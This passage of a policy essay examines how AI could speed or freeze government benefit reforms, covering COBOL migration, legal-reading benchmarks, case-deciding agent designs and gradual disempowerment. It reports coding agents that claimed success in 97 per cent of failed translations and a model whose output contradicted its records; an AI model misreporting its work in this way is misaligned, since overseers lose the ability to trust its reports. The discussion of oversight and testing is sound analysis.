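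An "unless" that can be read two ways is usually a mistake, and writing the rule as code is a good way to find it. Simple criteria also help applicants, who can work out in advance whether they qualify and do not depend on a clerk's mood. But drafters may remove deliberate vagueness along with the accidental kind, because both are awkward to program.

Researchers could test the effect of Denmark's requirement by counting how often benefit laws leave a decision to an official's judgement, before and after 2018, and comparing the trend with Sweden's or Norway's. They would also need the drafts, because the final law does not show which rules were dropped for being hard to encode. A ministry could help by publishing a short list of the dropped rules with each bill, so that parliament could ask to restore any of them.

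## AI that rewrites old code and old regulations

Rules as code mainly helps with future laws, and few people can write both laws and software. AI might ease that shortage, and it might also help rewrite governments' old software and regulations.

The case for optimism is that many of the stuck reforms lacked skilled labour, which AI can now supply. The Dutch tax office could not hire enough people who knew Cool:Gen. Revising Florida's Medicaid letters would have taken more than two years' worth of programming hours. If AI cut that work to a tenth and the contractor passed on the saving, the revision would take less than a quarter of one year's hours. Nobody administering French housing benefit had an overview of the law, but a language model can at least read all of it.

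*Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, extends this argument to regulations. Cato counts more than a million restrictions in US federal rules, which would take one person three and a half years to read. It thinks AI may be the best chance of clearing them away because politicians lack the will.

### Recovering what an old program does

Models have been trained on much less COBOL than Python or JavaScript, as OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* acknowledged in October 2026. According to OpenAI, a bigger problem is that important rules often survive only in the code. Anyone translating such a program has to use the program itself as the specification.

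Suppose the invented heating allowance has run on a COBOL program since 1988 and everyone who wrote it has retired. A team with an AI agent would first find out which files and nightly jobs are still in use. The agent would trace each payment back through the code to the inputs that affect it, then write out the rule in plain words for benefit staff to check. The team would run the old program on thousands of past and made-up claims and save the results as tests. The agent would then write a new program in Java, the team would run it on the same claims, and someone would investigate each difference. Before the switch, both programs would process live claims for a few months, with only the old one issuing payments.

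The differences can be tiny. By default, COBOL cuts off extra decimal places, while the new program might round them. Fifty-two per cent of $500.01 is $260.0052, so the COBOL program would pay $260.00 and the new one $260.01.

It is harder to know what to do when the old program is wrong. The allowance is for households with an income below €1,600, but suppose the programmer in 1988 wrote, in effect:

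```
if income <= 1600 then pay 50
```

Households with exactly €1,600 have received €50 a month ever since. An exact translation keeps paying them and passes every test, while a translation that follows the statute fails one test and looks faulty. Comparing the two programs can't show which is right, so someone has to read the law. The ministry then has to decide whether to stop the payments or change the law to match them.

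Old policies survive in the same way. The program might still exclude lodgers because of a circular that the ministry withdrew in 1996. The saved results would then include wrongful refusals of lodgers alongside correct decisions, with nothing to distinguish them.

Translating old code first and correcting the rules later is usually safer, because the team can then treat every difference between the old and new systems' results as a translation error. But a successful translation at first reproduces the old policy in a newer language. After Britain moved its Jobseeker's Allowance system to new infrastructure without redesigning it, officials could reportedly still change the rates only once a year. A rewrite might have made the rates easier to change, but programmers would also have had to untangle the links between benefits.

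An AI agent that can work in COBOL could also amend the old program directly. For a single urgent reform, this is probably quicker than translating it, and the agency would not have to wait for its new system. But the agency would then have less reason to replace the old one.

### How well current models translate

*Code Migration* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, measures how well models translate code by giving them working programs to rebuild in another language. Thirty of the programs are open-source tools written in five modern languages, and ten are COBOL programs, some of which imitate business systems with nightly jobs and terminal screens. The model can see the source code but not the tests. A separate checker rejects any submission that merely wraps the original program or contains the expected answers.

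At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 69.8 per cent of the hidden tests, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. A February preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 17.3 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 took about three hours and twenty minutes per program and cost $46.

Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test for any of the 120 translations between modern languages, and it did so for only six. A benefits agency could not use a program that fails 30 per cent of its tests, but it would give the model the failed tests and have it try again. The score therefore mostly indicates how much work is left after one unaided attempt.

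The averages imply that the leading models also scored about 70 per cent on the COBOL programs. So did GPT 5.5, which ranked eighteenth overall. When models of such different ability get the same score, a few very hard tasks or faulty tests may be limiting all their scores. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.

A model's own report is a poor guide to whether a translation worked. Factory, which sells coding agents, tested models from early 2026 on old programming languages and found that in 97 per cent of failures the agent had reported success. Current models are much better, but an agency would still want to run the old and new programs side by side before using the new one to pay pensions.

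### Social Security's COBOL

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has one of the largest conversion projects. It had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016 and has not substantially updated its core systems since the 1980s, according to Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* (DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team). In 2016, the Government Accountability Office listed 162 COBOL subsystems used for retirement benefits alone.

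Insurance Journal (2025) reported in April 2025 that the agency planned to use AI to help upgrade this code and expected the work to take three years and cost about $1 billion, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. That is roughly $17 per line of COBOL. Judging by what Vals AI paid, little of the money would go to the models, and most would presumably go to staff, testing and new infrastructure.

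Twenty months later, there seems to be no public report of how much code the agency has converted or how well the new code works. The improvements it has reported are to its website. The portal where people see their benefit records used to be offline for 29 hours a week and is now available around the clock, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside SSA’s Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services*. The portal handled 43 per cent more transactions in the first months of fiscal year 2026 than in the same period two years earlier. These changes help claimants, but they do not make the benefit formula easier to amend.

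Meanwhile, the modernisation has become a reason to postpone other changes. According to the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, the agency will carry out many auditor recommendations that require new programming as part of the modernisation "rather than incorporating them into our old systems". The Dutch tax office made the same choice, which sensibly avoids programming everything twice. These changes will arrive sooner if AI shortens the conversion, but they will be late if the conversion is late.

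Before AI, the federal government had a poor record of modernising old systems. In 2019 GAO named the ten critical systems that agencies most needed to modernise. By February 2025 the agencies had finished three, and four of the others were on GAO's new list of 11 in July 2025. Some agencies gave completion dates for the systems on the new list, ranging from September 2026 to 2031. The Defense and Energy departments had no plan for theirs. An AI agent could draft such a plan in an afternoon, but the department would still have to fund it and put someone in charge.

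Savings have also been slow to appear. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that by June 2025 a federal fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 modernisation projects, 11 of which had saved a total of $13.5 million. Expected savings from 24 projects total $1.06 billion. Agencies started most of this work before today's AI models existed, so the figures are a baseline for judging AI projects, not evidence against them.

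### Turning benefit law into code

Translating old code preserves its programmers' interpretation of the law. An agency can instead have a model write a new program from the legal text, which would remove the 1988 mistake but might introduce new ones.

The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, released in March 2025, describes four experiments in which Georgetown University researchers applied AI to the rules for food aid and Medicaid. The researchers asked chatbots about specific policies and had models summarise policies in a form that computers can process. They also tried to get better code by training models further on examples and by using retrieval, in which software looks up the relevant passages of law and gives them to the model with the question. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the experiments are now more useful as a design to repeat than for their results.

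The evidence is better on whether AI can find and read the law correctly, which it has to do before it can encode anything. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food aid debts from unemployment benefits. They took the correct answers from an annual survey that takes Labor Department lawyers more than six months to compile.

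The best tool was STARA, which some of the researchers had helped build at Stanford University. It splits a statute into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on. A language model then classifies each provision as relevant or not. STARA matched the official answer 83 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for a commercial tool from LexisNexis and 58 per cent for one from Westlaw.

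Many of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually the lawyers' omissions. For example, the official list named ten states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA found nine of them and five more, including active programmes in Maryland and Vermont. With such omissions corrected, its accuracy was 92 per cent. The lawyers must therefore have been wrong on at least 9 per cent of the questions, or nearly 150, so the tool did about as well as they did.

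The corrected figure is probably a little too high. The researchers mostly checked cases where STARA and the official survey disagreed, so they could easily have missed provisions that both overlooked. They did not recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so those scores may be somewhat too low.

An accuracy of 92 per cent still leaves about 130 wrong answers, or two to three per state. A mistake in a survey misleads its readers, but the same mistake in an eligibility system could cause thousands of people to be refused benefits. The tools tended to confuse related legal concepts and misread exceptions, which are common in benefit law. A lawyer would have to check the result line by line, which is easier in a language like Catala, where each paragraph of law appears above its code.

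Nor would faster encoding have supplied the missing data that held up the Medicaid reprogramming of 2026.

### San Francisco's 528 reports

Repealing a rule can be simpler than encoding one, because nobody has to build anything. San Francisco's municipal codes and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, and many provisions require city departments to write reports. The City Attorney's Office used an AI tool called STARA to find all of these requirements. Some were plainly obsolete, such as one for a report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, when the city had already removed all the racks.

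The tool only produced the list. According to Apolitical, city lawyers checked every result by hand and went through the results with each department. The table starts with figures from *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025) and ends with San Francisco Public Press's number for the final ordinance.

| Stage | Reports |
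|---|---|
| Found by STARA | 528 |
| Open to change by ordinary ordinance | 488 |
| Proposed for deletion, June 2025 | 140 |
| Proposed for modification, June 2025 | 34 |
| Eliminated by the ordinance, July 2026 | About 140 |

Most of the 40 reports the city could not change this way were required by the City Charter or tied to measures voters approved. The final number of deletions may be slightly under 140, because the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, restored several reports before the vote.

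The City Attorney introduced the ordinance on 5 June 2025, and the supervisors adopted it on 21 July 2026. Mission Local (2026) reported that they had been due to vote on 30 June, but several could not identify all the changes in the 362-page document. The official summary did not mention every change. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she "ran it through Claude" to understand the bill.

She found political questions among the routine changes, such as whether the city should keep tracking whether women earn as much as men. The ordinance also reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder considered a threat to civil liberties. In the two weeks before the next vote, the supervisors restored reports including those on sexual harassment and domestic violence data, according to Mission Local. The ordinance then passed seven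 to four. Melgar voted against it, although she agreed with most of the changes.

The delay was therefore partly useful. If the supervisors had approved the list as it stood on 30 June, the city would have lost reports that they decided to keep after reviewing them. A search tool can find two reports that overlap or an office that no longer exists, but the supervisors have to decide whether the public needs an annual surveillance audit.

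Cato wants federal agencies to do the same with the Code of Federal Regulations, which is about six times as long. Cato accepts that people would still have to approve each repeal. Federal agencies would probably find the later steps harder than San Francisco did. Dropping a report mostly saves work for the staff who write it, but repealing a safety or benefit rule can affect millions of people and may also require software changes.

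### What ten times faster coding would save

Suppose a reform takes 18 months from the first decision to the first correct payment, and coding takes 40 per cent of that, or 7.2 months. These figures are illustrative. If AI makes coding *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the total time *T* in months is

*T* = 18 × (0.6 + 0.4/*s*).

With *s* = 10, *T* is about 11.5 months. Coding takes three weeks instead of seven months, but the reform takes only 36 per cent less time. Even if coding were instant, the reform would take 10.8 months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

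The remaining time goes to deciding what to do, getting legal authority, buying the work, obtaining data and testing. AI can help with some of these steps too. The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the time for procurement, data and testing. The table's split of time between steps is invented.

| Step | Before AI (months) | Coding ten times faster | Three other steps twice as fast as well |
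|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Legal authority | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Procurement | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Data | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Coding | 7.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Testing | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Total | 18.0 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

In this example, halving three smaller steps saves another 3.4 months, about half as much as the tenfold gain in coding saved. After that, the decision and the legal authority take up almost half of the remaining time.

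Even a large gain in speed may come too late in an emergency. With the same proportions, faster coding would have cut the time American states reportedly needed to implement Senator Sasse's cap in 2020 to about four or five months, but the $600 supplement lasted only four months.

The calculation follows a single reform, though, so it leaves out the time reforms spend waiting to begin. Dutch tax reforms can wait years for a few specialists to start on them. If AI let those specialists do several times as much, most of the wait could disappear, and the time saved would be far more than 36 per cent. Texas could gain in a similar way. AI should therefore help most where programmers are scarce and politicians have already agreed on what they want.

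### Approvals and the people who read them

Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, expects much of the delay to remain even with better technology. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), she argues that laws lose their flexibility as they pass down a hierarchy. Each layer of officials interprets them more strictly than the one above, because an official who insists on every precaution rarely gets blamed when something goes wrong.

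Her main example is a federal law on information security. It lists about 300 safeguards, from which a team should choose those that suit its software. In practice, managers and compliance officers make teams implement all of them, which adds months or even years and leaves less time for testing. She also says federal agencies take an average of four years to make a rule through public notice and comment.

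In the summer of 2020, Pahlka worked on the backlog at California's unemployment agency. The agency had about 5,000 staff, none of whom understood how all its systems worked together. It had been trying to buy a new system for eleven years. Faster coding would not have sped up the purchase, but a model that could explain the existing systems might have helped the agency decide what it needed.

Pahlka was writing about the safeguards that governments were then placing on their own use of AI, and feared that officials would apply them just as rigidly. She recommends employing more people who understand both the technology and the service, and letting them use their judgement. She does not want to abolish the safeguards. Some slow steps are worth keeping, such as asking for new legislation, which officials avoided doing before Robodebt.

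AI can speed up parts of an approval without removing it. An agent could fill in the paperwork for 300 security controls, or sort thousands of public comments by subject. Cato reports that when Honolulu introduced a system to catch errors in applications for residential building permits, completion times fell by 70 per cent. But Honolulu was applying existing rules to individual applications, and officials who approve a new rule or system must consider more than whether a form is complete. They also have to answer for the result, so they may insist on reading the documents themselves, even if they were produced quickly.

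Faster drafting can also give reviewers more to read. San Francisco used AI to get rid of unnecessary procedures, and the resulting ordinance was 362 pages long. Angela Calvillo, the clerk of the city's board, said she could not review and accurately summarise it in two days. She told a committee that in future she would add a procedure, sending overly complex bills back to the City Attorney's Office to split into "bite-sized ordinances".

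## AI agents that decide cases: who can change the policy?

AI agents could do the casework themselves instead of rewriting the software behind it. An agent would read the application, ask for missing documents, decide the case and write the letter. How easily a government could change its policy would depend on where the agent gets its rules.

A *rule-calling agent* collects the facts, passes them to rules written in conventional code and reports the result. A *policy-reading agent* is a language model that reads the current policy text for each case and applies it, much as a clerk would. A *case-trained model* is trained on thousands of past decisions and predicts what officials would have decided. Real systems may mix these designs, but each design responds differently when the policy is amended.

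Suppose a woman loses her heating allowance when her sister moves in for three months to nurse her, because the sister's wage counts towards the income limit. Parliament then decides that, from 1 March, someone who moves in for up to six months to care for a sick resident no longer counts as part of the household. The woman should then get her allowance back.

### The rule-calling agent

A programmer still has to add the exception for carers to the calculation of household income, along with two new inputs for why the person moved in and how long they will stay. The agent makes this information easier to collect because it can ask the applicant or find the answer in a doctor's letter, without a new form or a link to another register. Otherwise, the change takes as long as any other structural change.

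The agency can easily check that the program has changed by running the woman's case for February and for March. It should get a refusal for February and a payment for March every time.

The weak point is what the agent feeds into the program. If the agent never asks about the sister, the program treats her as an ordinary member of the household, and the old policy continues in a system that passes all its tests. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models simulated files from public services, such as a hospital's ward plans and a city's budget proposals. They asked for a short summary of the files, and the models produced something in 86 per cent of runs but opened the main records in only half of them. This was a laboratory test and better models now exist, but an agency should still check a sample of the inputs against the documents.

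### The policy-reading agent

When an official edits a paragraph of the policy manual, the agent can apply the new wording to the next case without a change request. The agent can also handle details no programmer foresaw, such as whether a cousin who sleeps at an applicant's home four nights a week has "moved in".

But models also retain older law from their training. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with German statutes. They asked two models 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a notice to quit. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. Without any legal text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24 per cent. The models usually applied the old rule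 without expressing doubt. When software looked up the version of the statute in force on the relevant date and gave it to them, both scored between 83 and 87 per cent. Letting them search the web helped much less.

A model can reach the correct outcome through faulty reasoning. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a model could be right by luck, and ChatGPT-5.1's unaided reasoning was fully correct in none of the 115 cases. An agency that checked only who got paid might conclude that the amendment had taken effect when it had not. It would also need to read a sample of the agent's reasons or compare the agent's decisions with an encoded version of the rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes such a system, which checks the explanations California's food aid agency gave in real appeal cases against encoded eligibility rules.

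Models can also apply a new rule to cases that the old one still governs. If the agency decides in April on a claim for February, the old household rule still applies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on real court cases from the years after China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. All nine scored over 70 per cent when the new code governed the case and under 25 per cent when an older statute did, mostly because they cited the new code anyway. They could usually tell the old and new provisions apart when asked directly. A hint about how to choose between versions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on cases under older statutes from under 15 per cent to about 50 per cent.

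So a model's memory does not always favour old practice. Either way, the agency should have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose the version by date, as Prior and colleagues did. *BabelSafe* (2026), a study of content moderation, gives some further support for supplying the rules with each case. Its model handled recently added rules as well as the original ones, although the researchers had also trained it on the new rules.

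The agency also has to find its old circulars, training slides and web pages. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. The circular excluding lodgers, which the ministry withdrew in 1996, could mislead the agent in the same way if it is still in the folder the agent searches.

Even the right text may not express what its drafters meant. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that compensates passengers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel". An agent that follows these words refuses to pay a delayed passenger who still wants to fly, although the airline meant to pay them too. Agents with conventional forms of memory got almost no cases like this right. The researchers, most of them at Google Cloud, built a system in which a developer corrects the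 agent during test runs and the agent stores the corrected interpretation. This closed as much as 82 per cent of the gap to a human benchmark.

Such a memory lets a developer quickly repair a badly worded rule, but it also moves part of the policy from the manual into notes that the developer controls. If the developer's correction leads the agent to record that "care" means medical nursing, not cooking or shopping, some families lose the allowance because of a decision that neither parliament nor the ministry made.

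### The case-trained model

In this design, the model learned from past decisions that officials refused households with two wages above the limit, so the agency cannot change the policy by editing a paragraph. It needs examples of cases in which a carer's wage was not counted. Its old files probably contain few, because caseworkers had no reason to record why a relative had moved in. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) observes that policy and organisational rules influence what child welfare workers write down, and the same is presumably true of benefit offices. Officials would therefore have to decide a few hundred new cases by hand before the model had enough examples to learn from.

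*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) fits simple decision trees to records of which homeless people caseworkers placed in transitional housing and which in emergency shelters. It treats the trees' predictions as what a typical caseworker of that period would have done. Those predictions are useful for studying when caseworkers depart from the norm, but once an agency amends its policy, it no longer wants the decisions that were typical before.

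As a stopgap, the agency could put the new rule in the model's instructions. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests whether models trained on one policy follow a changed version given in their instructions. The paper's training method did better than the alternatives, but the tasks involved images and software tools, not benefit claims.

It can be hard to tell whether retraining has worked. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) compares two versions of a small model, one trained under an old policy and one under its replacement. The two sets of training data gave conflicting answers for 32 invented cases. But the two versions produced identical plans on 80 test cases that did not mention the policy, so no one could tell from these tests which version had learned the new rule. Salas presents this as a single example and does not say how common it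 is.

Adding corrected cases leaves the old ones in the training data. Salas recommends checking every training example against the current rule, discarding those that fail and training a new model. As a shortcut, he also tried tracing recorded links between each rule and the examples that depended on it. Across six invented amendments, this found all 40 instances in which an example had become wrong, but only 34 after he deleted one link per amendment. Checking every example is more reliable, but it requires a program that can apply the new rule. An agency would therefore have to encode the carer exception anyway, which removes much of the reason to train a model on past decisions.

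| | Rule-calling agent | Policy-reading agent | Case-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must edit | The program, and the questions the agent asks | One paragraph, and every old document that contradicts it | The training cases |
| Likely time to take effect | Weeks to months | Minutes to days | Months, unless a prompt can override the training |
| How to check | Run test cases | Run test cases repeatedly and read the reasons | Check every training case, since outputs may look the same |
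| Pull towards old practice | Missing inputs | Memory and outdated documents | Everything the model has learned |
| Who can change the policy | Programmers, on the agency's orders | Anyone who can edit the manual, the prompt or the memory | Whoever chooses the training cases |

### Do language models prefer to leave things alone?

Models may also be generally biased towards inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, 13 of them moral. On the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. For example, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they tended to recommend the status quo when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. In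 further experiments, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training did not show them. Developers could therefore reduce the biases. The models in the study date from 2024.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models differ widely in how biased they are towards inaction. They asked about each situation twice, changing what would happen if nobody intervened. In one version an injured deer will suffer unless you ask a friend to put it down, and in the other the friend will put it down unless you object. Inaction leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions, so a model that chooses it both times is biased towards inaction itself. Eight models did this in between 6 and 55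 per cent of 218 scenarios. In all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model did it less, and Llama's rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose to intervene both times in 23 per cent of scenarios. The average rate was 30 per cent on these scenarios, which the researchers had picked because they divide moral philosophers, and about 17 per cent on a random sample from the full set.

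These are moral dilemmas, and a benefits agency mostly applies rules, so the rates do not carry over. If a similar bias did appear in casework, an agent would favour people already on the allowance and make it harder for others to get it, because doing nothing means continuing to pay existing recipients and refusing new applicants. It would also disadvantage families who lost the allowance because of a carer, since helping them requires reversing an earlier decision. The agency could test for this by giving the agent the same facts once as a new claim and once as a review of a current payment.

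Consistency is a related problem. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of two options affected three models' choices in 30 to 66 per cent of comparisons. It also measured the models' biases of judgement, including a preference for the status quo, using tests from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which has 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Prompts meant to reduce these judgement biases made the models slightly less accurate, so an agency cannot assume that an instruction to be impartial will help and should measure its effect.

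None of these experiments observed a government office. They justify testing an agent before it decides claims, but they are weak evidence that AI would hold back reform. The old documents and training cases described above seem more likely to do so.

### Change from above and change from below

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) expect AI to make governments easier to redirect. They point out that a president's order often has no effect until civil servants change what they do, which is slow because there are many of them and they have long careers. If AI agents replaced civil servants, an executive could turn a welfare programme against one group "with a single prompt change". Schneier and Sanders accept that the same power could help a newly elected government keep its promises.

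Law professors Hartzog and Silbey predict in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI will make institutions rigid. They say institutions adapt because the people in them argue, learn from each other and take risks. In their view, AI takes over choices that people used to discuss, and so removes the reflection and conflict that can lead to change.

Both predictions could come true in the same agency because they are about different people. In a paper office, a minister who wants to exclude carers from the household has to get hundreds of clerks to do it, while a single clerk can leave the sister out this afternoon and tell her manager why the rule is unfair. With a policy-reading agent, the minister can change every decision overnight, but no clerk is there to make an exception or complain. The agent therefore speeds up changes ordered by the minister and slows those that would have started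 with clerks.

Hartzog and Silbey overstate their case when they call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. Their draft relies largely on sociological theory, and offices staffed by people can be rigid too. Robodebt supports part of their argument, because the department lost a source of warnings when it stopped officers from phoning employers. But it also ignored the warnings it still received from its own staff.

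An agent could report unfair rules too, if someone designed it to. The models that Kozachek and Srivastava tested seldom did anything similar on their own. The files they were given contained problems that needed a decision, such as gaps in the records or unequal provision. With open-ended instructions, the models read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced work in only 19 per cent. Telling them to look at the files and see what needed doing made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and worked on at least one of the problems in 87 per cent of runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote something that contradicted the records. An agency that wants to hear about families like the two sisters should therefore make reporting an explicit task and have someone check the reports.

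Officials also slow change because they differ from one another. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a civil service has to carry out the legislature's wishes but also to keep the state stable over the long term. The second task depends partly on officials with different moral outlooks, who correct each other and sometimes question instructions. Suppose each of 200 caseworkers has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to an unlawful instruction. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is

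1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997 per cent.

If one model replaces all the caseworkers, has the same 5 per cent chance of objecting and reacts the same way in every case, the chance of any objection is 5 per cent. Real caseworkers influence one another, and an objection achieves little if managers ignore it. Still, replacing many people with one model removes most of the chances for somebody to notice a problem. Schmitz and Bryson do not reject AI in government, but they want it to leave humans clearly accountable and let staff check that it works.

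The legal scholar Michael Livermore worries that a governing coalition could use an algorithm to keep its advantages. His example, in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, is Albania, whose government announced that an AI system would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks the system may be defensible because it aims to stop corruption. But officials who award contracts can also respond to local pressure and build alliances that challenge the people in power. Even criteria that look neutral might end this. For example, a hypothetical rule that favours firms with ten years of public contracts would help those that did well under earlier governments.

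Livermore was writing about an announcement, so the Albanian case illustrates only what a coalition could do. A coalition can fix its preferences beyond its own term only if its successors cannot easily rewrite the criteria. A model trained on cases would suit that purpose best, because successors would find no criteria to delete. If the criteria are in a prompt, the next government can replace them on its first day, which brings back the danger that Schneier and Sanders describe.

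Livermore does not think that having a person approve each decision is enough protection, because isolated workers clicking "approve" have only formal control. The few overrides at the US Department of Veterans Affairs give his view some support. He wants to preserve offices where people can argue with each other and with their superiors. One way to do this would be to let human caseworkers decide a random tenth of all claims. That would cost money, but it would keep people who know the work and let the agency compare the agent's decisions with theirs.

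Suppliers can also change decisions. Kozachek and Srivastava had to replace one of their ten models partway through their study because their provider no longer offered it. A benefits agency in that position would have a different model deciding cases without any change in the law. Schneier and Sanders say that AI companies can alter how their models behave without outsiders noticing, and may do so to please political leaders. An agency can protect itself by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running them whenever the model changes.

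### Rules that nobody announced

Talbert, who criticised the change to the immigration detention tool, argues that mandatory software can act as a binding rule without the usual public consultation. His main example is eCAT, a program that the Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use. It takes them through a five-step test in a set order and produces the official explanation of the decision. In one update, the agency changed eCAT to stop examiners from mistakenly relying on rule 204.00 to decide a claim, but it did not change the regulation itself.

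The update may well have prevented errors. Talbert is more concerned about software that blocks a lawful line of reasoning. Examiners then cannot use that reasoning in any of their cases, and it never appears in the explanations of their decisions. A court reviewing a decision has no reason to ask about it, because the judge cannot see that the software blocked it.

Talbert proposes treating a system as a possible rule if officials must use it in decisions that affect people's legal interests, it limits lawful reasoning across cases, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Agencies could object that they may set internal procedures without consultation and may develop policy case by case. He replies that a limit built into the software applies before anyone opens a case and that the examiner cannot adjust it.

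An instruction to a policy-reading agent could easily meet all three conditions. If someone adds a line telling the agent to count only medical nursing as care, the agent will apply it to every claim and explain each refusal as if the law required it. Because prompts are written in plain language, publishing them would let applicants and their lawyers see the restriction. Publication would help less with a case-trained model, where the restriction may result from somebody leaving certain files out of the training data.

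If an agency held a full consultation for every edit, it would lose the speed that makes the policy-reading agent attractive. Talbert would exempt small changes that barely affect outcomes. To identify them, an agency could run its test cases before and after each edit. It would publish every edit with its date, but consult the public only when the edit ruled out lawful reasoning or changed more than a small share of the results.

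### Agents that follow the law automatically

Some designers want agents to apply legal changes without waiting for the agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an architecture in which each agent is listed in an independent public register and linked to a person or organisation responsible for it. Before the agent acts, software checks the action against machine-readable instruments, which can include the legislation and court rulings in force at that moment. The carer exception would then apply from midnight on 1 March. The paper does not yet show that this works in practice, and it lists empirical validation and a basis in legislation among its open questions.

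The idea assumes that software can detect when the law has changed. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which tests models on legal change, lists seven ways one legal act can affect another. Some are easy to miss. A new act can replace an old one without mentioning it, for instance by setting different tax bands, and a published correction can alter a threshold. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that the law can also change while the text stays the same, when a court gives a provision a new meaning. An automatic system has to receive that ruling in a form it can use. Such a system would have missed the Australian tribunal's early decisions on Robodebt, because the tribunal did not publish them.

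Someone also has to decide which source the agent follows when two conflict. Under Robodebt, the department's practice of averaging incomes contradicted the Social Security Act. An agent that put the department's instructions first would have averaged everyone's income, perhaps more thoroughly than the staff did. One that put the Act first might have refused. That would have stopped the scheme, but it would also have let software overrule a minister's department on a point of law. A safer design would have the agent pause the affected cases and send the conflict to a lawyer outside the department.

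Applying a new rule immediately can also be a mistake. The court blocked Medicaid's severity test before most states had begun to apply it. Agents that updated themselves could have applied it as soon as it took effect, and officials would then have had to find and reverse the resulting refusals.

Automatic updating also gives power to whoever maintains the official register of current law. An error or deliberate change in it would reach every connected agency at once. The register's operator should therefore publish each change before agents use it and allow a few days for objections, with an exception for court orders that stop a harmful rule.

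## What frozen or easily redirected rules mean for gradual disempowerment

A benefit rule that underpays people harms them whether nobody can change it for three years or a minister can rewrite it overnight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about a larger loss. It argues that people could permanently lose the ability to steer their economies, cultures and governments, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

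### Why governments serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments mostly do what people want partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting. The other reason is that governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. They think this need may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. For example, states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the security forces, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup.

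AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI produces most economic output, taxes on that output can replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons can do the work of police officers and soldiers, and AI agents can decide cases and draft laws. Each step would look sensible to the government that took it, because AI is cheaper than staff and does not take bribes or object on principle, and because rival states are using it. Elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the voters.

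A formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood gives a sense of how the tax link could weaken. Writing *s* for labour's share of national income and *ε* for how strongly taxable earnings shrink as taxes rise, the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income, is

*s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*).

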